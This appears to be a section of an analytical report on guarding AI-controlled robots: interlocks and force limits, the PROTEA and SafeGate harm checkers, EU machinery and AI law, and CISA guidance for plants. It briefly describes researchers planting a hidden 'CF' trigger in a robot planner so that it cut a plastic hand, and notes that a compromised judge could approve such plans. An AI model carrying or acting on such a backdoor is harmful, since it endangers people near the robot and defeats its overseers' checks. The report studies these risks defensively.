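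Weak robots in Class I need less reliable control systems, usually at "performance level b", which allows fewer than one dangerous failure of a safety function per 100,000 hours. RoboGuard's 2.3% gives an idea of the distance between the two fields, though it isn't directly comparable because it counts plans under deliberate attack. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which tests how well AI models judge physical hazards, also treats such reliability levels as a goal that AI systems have yet to reach. It found that models given less computing time usually judged worse, which is a problem for a check that has to be quick.

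The older devices are reliable largely because they do so little. A light curtain can't mistake a doll for an apple because it doesn't identify objects. It also stops the machine for a falling sheet of paper, which is acceptable around a press but would be very annoying in a kitchen. An emergency stop needs somebody nearby who notices the problem in time to press it. In Anthropic's first robot dog experiment, the organiser managed to stop the robot only by grabbing it.

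Force limits don't require recognition either, but the safe limit depends on what the robot is holding. Pressing with 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag, over 10 square centimetres of padded gripper is fairly gentle. The same force on one square millimetre of a knife's tip produces a thousand times the pressure. A kitchen robot would therefore need a stricter limit for sharp tools than for an empty gripper, or no access to sharp tools.

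The model must also be unable to change any such limit. A speed cap isn't an interlock if it's a setting in software that the model or an intruder can edit. The Unitree G1's collision detection reportedly has this weakness. According to ANSI, the American standards body, ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements in 2025.

The standard doesn't cover most of the home and street robots in this report. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public from the standard's scope. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots.

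### The same movement with a different bottle

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates action safety, which concerns physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. A robot that serves someone bleach instead of water can meet the requirements of action safety but not decision safety. The movement is the same for either bottle, so a light curtain or a filter that checks speed, force and distance will allow both.

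Physical checks don't cover the purpose of a robot's task, so they should be combined with a check that does. A speed limit still protects a child from a collision, whatever the robot is fetching. Physical limits can also prevent some harmful tasks. For example, a household can keep bleach in a cupboard that the robot can't open. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google system that combines high-level reasoning about meaning with lower-level collision avoidance.

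*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Binghamton University in New York that is designed to detect harmful plans, even when each step looks harmless. The system first cuts its description of the home down to the objects the plan involves. A language model then judges whether each step is harmful, given the current state of those objects and the steps so far. The robot stops if the model finds a step harmful. Otherwise, another call to the model updates the description before the next step.

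Popular Science gives the example of a robot that throws away a cardboard box after putting someone's medicine in it. If PROTEA works as intended, the check runs like this:

| Step | What the memory contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Put the medicine in the box | The box is empty | Continue |
| Carry the box to the kitchen | The medicine is in the box | Continue |
| Throw the box in the bin | The medicine is in the box | Stop |

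Without the memory, the last step is just a robot throwing away a box.

To test this, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless household plans and inserted 91 harmful behaviours that they had written themselves. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They tried six language models as the judge and compared PROTEA with simply showing the judge the whole plan at once. For the three models that did best with the whole plan, the results were:

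| Judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Correct alarms: whole plan | Correct alarms: PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3 mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

Judging step by step made these models flag more harmless actions without catching more harmful plans. They flagged a robot for walking towards a bin and classified throwing away clean towels as an attack. PROTEA helped the other three much more. Two of them, Phi-4 and Mixtral, had caught only about half of the harmful plans when given everything at once. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may apply poorly to current models, which might not need such help.

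Each plan took an average of 22 to 26 calls to the model, and from 25 seconds to more than three minutes depending on the judge. That delay may be tolerable before a robot tidies a room, but not while it is catching a falling cup.

False alarms would also be a larger share of all alarms in a real home than in the test, because harmful plans are rarer in a home. Suppose a judge catches 95% of harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, the judge will raise about 51 alarms per 1,000 plans, and about 50 of them will be false. The owner will probably learn to override the judge, as people do with confirmation requests.

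PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and that the robot's description of the home is accurate. The first assumption matters because planners can be corrupted. According to Popular Science, the same university group planted a hidden trigger in one, so that adding the letters "CF" to a request to cut an apple made the robot cut a plastic hand instead. A judge from the same compromised source might approve such a plan. Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate", which seems fair but is well short of a guarantee.

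Even a perfect safety check can't assess a command without the necessary information. SafeGate, Obi and colleagues' system, can therefore ask a person for help instead of accepting or rejecting a command. In one of their examples, the command is to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, but it doesn't specify which bottle or what it contains. Of the 21 commands on which SafeGate asked for help, RoboGuard would have carried out 15.

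Deciding when to ask is difficult. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 93% of the safe ones, but it asked about only 28% of the commands that the researchers considered ambiguous. GPT-4o, instructed to make the same three-way choice, asked about 91% of the ambiguous commands but also about 48% of the safe ones, including routine requests such as bringing a towel from a shelf.

Asking the person who gave the order helps when the danger comes from missing information. It doesn't help if that person knows the bottle contains bleach, because they can lie and say it is water. The robot would then have to read the label or ask the person in the bedroom.

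## European machinery law and guidance for industrial plants

Engineers often choose which checks to put between an AI model and a robot's motors, but European Union law will soon require some of them. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and adds requirements on machine learning and cyberattacks, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. There is no transition period, but dealers may keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market before the regulation applied.

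The regulation covers factory and warehouse robots but not robotaxis, which come under vehicle law. Ovens and robot vacuums generally come under other product rules because they are household appliances. Machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories are also exempt.

### Requirements for a warehouse arm

Imagine a robot arm that moves boxes from a conveyor to pallets. A general AI model in a data centre receives pictures from the arm's cameras and sends back orders such as "put this box on pallet 4". The arm's own controller turns each order into movements. The regulation's requirements would affect this arm in several ways:

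| Requirement | Example for the arm |
|---|---|
| Errors in the control system must not lead to a hazard | A wrong order can't make the arm swing a box into a worker |
| A lost connection must not lead to a hazard | If the data centre stops answering, the arm keeps hold of its box and can still stop |
| Connecting another device, even a remote one, must not lead to a hazard | The model can't switch off the arm's speed limit |
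| The control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks | An intruder who sends false orders can't make the arm hit someone |
| The machine must protect safety-critical software and collect evidence of changes | The arm records any edit to the speed limit |
| A log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software for five years | An inspector can find out which version was running on the day of an accident |

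The manufacturer can choose how to achieve most of these results. If a fence, a speed limit or another safeguard makes the model's mistakes harmless, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the model never makes one. The requirements are mandatory, but if current technology can't fully achieve their aims, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible.

The tampering rules cover software on the arm better than software elsewhere. The arm has to collect evidence of changes to its installed software and settings, but the model runs on another company's server. If the provider replaced the model, the arm's log might not record the change.

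Some machines also learn new behaviour after they leave the factory. The manufacturer must set limits for their safety functions, and the control system must prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, a robot arm could learn to stack boxes faster, but it must not exceed a speed limit that protects people. The machines' software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their decisions and keep it for a year.

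Such a machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to define for an arm bolted to the floor, but the task is harder to define when the arm is controlled by a general model. If the manufacturer describes the task as "stack sealed boxes of up to 10 kilograms", it excludes cutting a box open with a knife, whereas "handle goods" would include almost anything. The regulation sets no clear limit on how broadly a manufacturer may describe a task, although a broader description brings more hazards into the risk assessment.

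### Supervising robots that move around

Further rules apply if the arm is mounted on a base that drives itself through the warehouse. The robot must work in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, and some robots will need both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person at a distance.

The supervisor can only start the robot, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see its movements and working area, directly or by camera. The robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when following the supervisor's orders. Similarly, Waymo's cars can reject advice from remote staff.

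The robot must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This prevents unsupervised driving, but if 50 robots depend on one supervision server, a fault in that server stops all 50. In a warehouse, such a stoppage mostly just costs money, since the stationary robots are unlikely to block an ambulance. The rules on supervision set no maximum number of robots per supervisor, so one person could receive dozens of alerts at once, as Waymo's staff did during the San Francisco blackout.

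Under the regulation, a remote control for a mobile machine must affect only the intended machine, and the machine must respond only to its intended control units. DJI's server didn't enforce this kind of separation for the company's vacuums, though the regulation wouldn't have applied to them.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, declare that the machines meet the requirements and attach the CE mark. A notified body, an independent organisation approved for such assessments, must assess products on a short list. The list includes safety components that rely on machine learning for their safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the notified body assesses only those systems.

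| Part of the warehouse system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Arm with ordinary safety software | The manufacturer |
| Separately sold scanner that detects people | Its manufacturer, if the scanner follows official standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning and slows the arm | A notified body |
| Cloud model that only chooses boxes | The manufacturer, as part of assessing the whole machine |

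According to Gowling WLG's summary, any machine that uses machine learning for safety functions will need outside certification. The legal wording is narrower, because it covers only systems that also have self-evolving behaviour, a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. It is therefore unclear whether the requirement applies to an image-based person detector that no longer changes after training, although such a detector can miss a person just as one that is still learning can.

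The cloud model has the broadest abilities of any part of the system but may get the least outside scrutiny. That is reasonable if the limits around it work whatever commands the model sends. But the manufacturer usually assesses those limits too, so the safety of a worker near the arm depends heavily on how careful the manufacturer is.

Manufacturers may also have to work without official standards, which allow products that meet them to be presumed compliant. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until these standards appear, manufacturers should base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology, or they may face liability.

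### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed a second set of requirements on some machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap and left the Machinery Regulation's start date unchanged. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply to high-risk AI in machinery.

The European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and incident reporting. Manufacturers may rely on official AI Act standards in the meantime. In principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to the French occupational safety body EUROGIP.

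The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which now covers components whose purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A model that only automates box handling has no safety purpose, but it might meet the second condition if a wrong command could injure someone. Even then, the AI Act normally treats such a component as high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment, so the requirements due in 2028 may never apply to the model that runs the arm.

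### Who is responsible when the model changes

The manufacturer is whoever makes a machine, or has it made, and sells it under their own name, or whoever makes a machine for their own use. A robot arm without a gripper or a particular job is often "partly completed machinery". The manufacturer of the finished machine is then the company that adds the gripper, the fence and the connection to the AI model. This is usually a specialist called an integrator, but a warehouse company that built the system for itself would be the manufacturer.

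A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after it is sold takes on the manufacturer's duties. A software change can qualify, but only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

| Change to the model | Likely result |
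|---|---|
| The provider releases an update of a kind that the integrator planned for | The integrator remains responsible |
| The warehouse switches to another model, and the fence and speed limit still protect people | No substantial modification |
| The warehouse switches to a model that throws boxes, and has to connect a new light curtain to the safety controller | The warehouse becomes the manufacturer and must have the change assessed |
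| The provider changes the model without warning, and the arm now needs new guards | Unclear, because the provider changed its own server, not the arm |

This test depends on the protective measures that a change requires, not on how differently the new model behaves. It gives integrators a reason to put limits outside the model, because they can then replace the model more freely. But the test can miss errors of judgement. If a new model more often put leaking cans of solvent next to a heater, the warehouse would be more dangerous, yet the replacement might not count as a substantial modification because fences and stronger bolts would not solve the problem.

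People who modify their own machines for private use don't become manufacturers, so a hobbyist could connect a robot dog to a chat model without taking on a manufacturer's duties.

### What the model's provider has to do

In the warehouse example, the Machinery Regulation imposes no duties on the model's provider. The provider would have duties if it sold software that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, because such software can itself be a safety component.

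The AI Act still applies to providers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Omnibus didn't postpone their duties (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*), and authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). These providers must document their models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them. This helps integrators, but general documentation may include little about how a model behaves when it controls a robot arm.

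Another duty in the AI Act would help more. When a different company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing. But this duty is in Article 25, which is neither among the articles that still apply to AI in machinery nor on the list of rules that the Commission must carry over by 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act settles some points that the Machinery Regulation leaves open. From 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin, manufacturers of connected products must fix security flaws after the sale, normally for at least five years. The Act covers remote software only if the manufacturer developed it or was responsible for its development. An integrator that connects a robot arm to a remote, off-the-shelf AI model would therefore have to repair flaws in the connection, but its security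 duties usually would not extend to the model.

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect in the model caused the arm to injure a worker, the worker could seek compensation from the integrator that built the model into the system and from the model's provider, even though machinery law gives the provider no duty to help prevent accidents. The warehouse couldn't claim for crushed stock under the directive, which excludes property used only for professional purposes.

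### Too many rules, or too few for the AI provider

Manufacturers object to complying with two laws for the same machine. Germany, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML lobbied hard for the machinery exemption, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed for it personally, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the proposal came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The European Parliament approved the whole Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)).

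The industry's complaints about cost are reasonable, because late standards had already made the AI Act more burdensome than lawmakers expected. Slow approval can also harm safety. If automatic braking for forklifts arrives two years late, drivers will have accidents that it could have prevented. But the AI Act already let manufacturers combine its risk and quality checks with their existing ones, so there was probably less duplication than the industry suggested. The new timetable also creates work, since some manufacturers will have to meet one set of requirements in January 2027 and another in August 2028.

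Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver stops in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

The article calls the wait a "two-year limbo", which is a little misleading because the AI Act's duties for such products were not due until August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for other products too. The Machinery Regulation also has some rules for machines that learn, including a requirement to keep records of their safety decisions for one year. But these records serve only to show authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation gives the forklift driver no right to see them. The article is right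 that following a standard can't make up for a missing legal duty.

The stronger criticism is that an AI provider with millions of customers can't assess every warehouse, and the integrator knows far more about the fence, the loads and the people nearby. That is a good reason to make the integrator responsible for the machine, but the integrator still shouldn't have to discover by itself that the model has changed. A duty to announce new versions, disclose known failures and keep the old version available for a time would be a fairly small burden on a provider. Integrators can ask for this in a contract, but a small integrator has little bargaining power against a large AI company.

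### Advice for plants and utilities

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as those in power stations, waterworks and factories. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is much more restrictive about language models than the Machinery Regulation. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and invent information.

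The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. This is easy when the AI only gives advice, such as a prediction that a pump's bearing will fail, because its recommendation can go through the plant's usual approval procedure. But a system that adjusts a valve every second makes 86,400 decisions a day, and nobody can review each one. For AI that changes control logic, the agencies therefore suggest that a person step in at certain points, based on safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. A waterworks might let the AI change a chemical dose by up to 2%, for example, and require an engineer's approval for anything larger.

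The guidance also recommends keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and setting thresholds that trigger the switch when the AI performs badly. Manual control works as a fallback only if staff still have the skills for it. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may lose these skills, and that false alarms can distract them and lead to further mistakes.

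The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant's network. The plant could send the pump's readings through a one-way link to a model elsewhere, and an engineer would receive the model's recommendation. An attacker who took over the model could then give the engineer bad advice but couldn't use that link to start the pump. The disadvantage is that the model can't respond to an emergency by itself.

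The warehouse arm couldn't work this way, because it needs continuous orders from the data centre. The Machinery Regulation permits such a connection if it can't lead to a hazard, while the guidance advises operators of critical infrastructure to avoid standing access. Following the guidance protects better against unforeseen hazards, but it rules out many of the uses that make a general model attractive.

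The Machinery Regulation binds companies that make or sell machines, and authorities can order a recall if a company ignores it. Member states must also set penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious breaches. The guidance is for the people who run the equipment every day, and following it is voluntary.

Operators can make some of this advice binding by writing it into their contracts with vendors. CISA and its partners recommend that operators require vendors to disclose details of any AI built into a product, notify them if the vendor learns that the AI may act wrongly, and give them control over switching it off. They also suggest asking whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. A large utility can probably get such terms, but a small water company may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.
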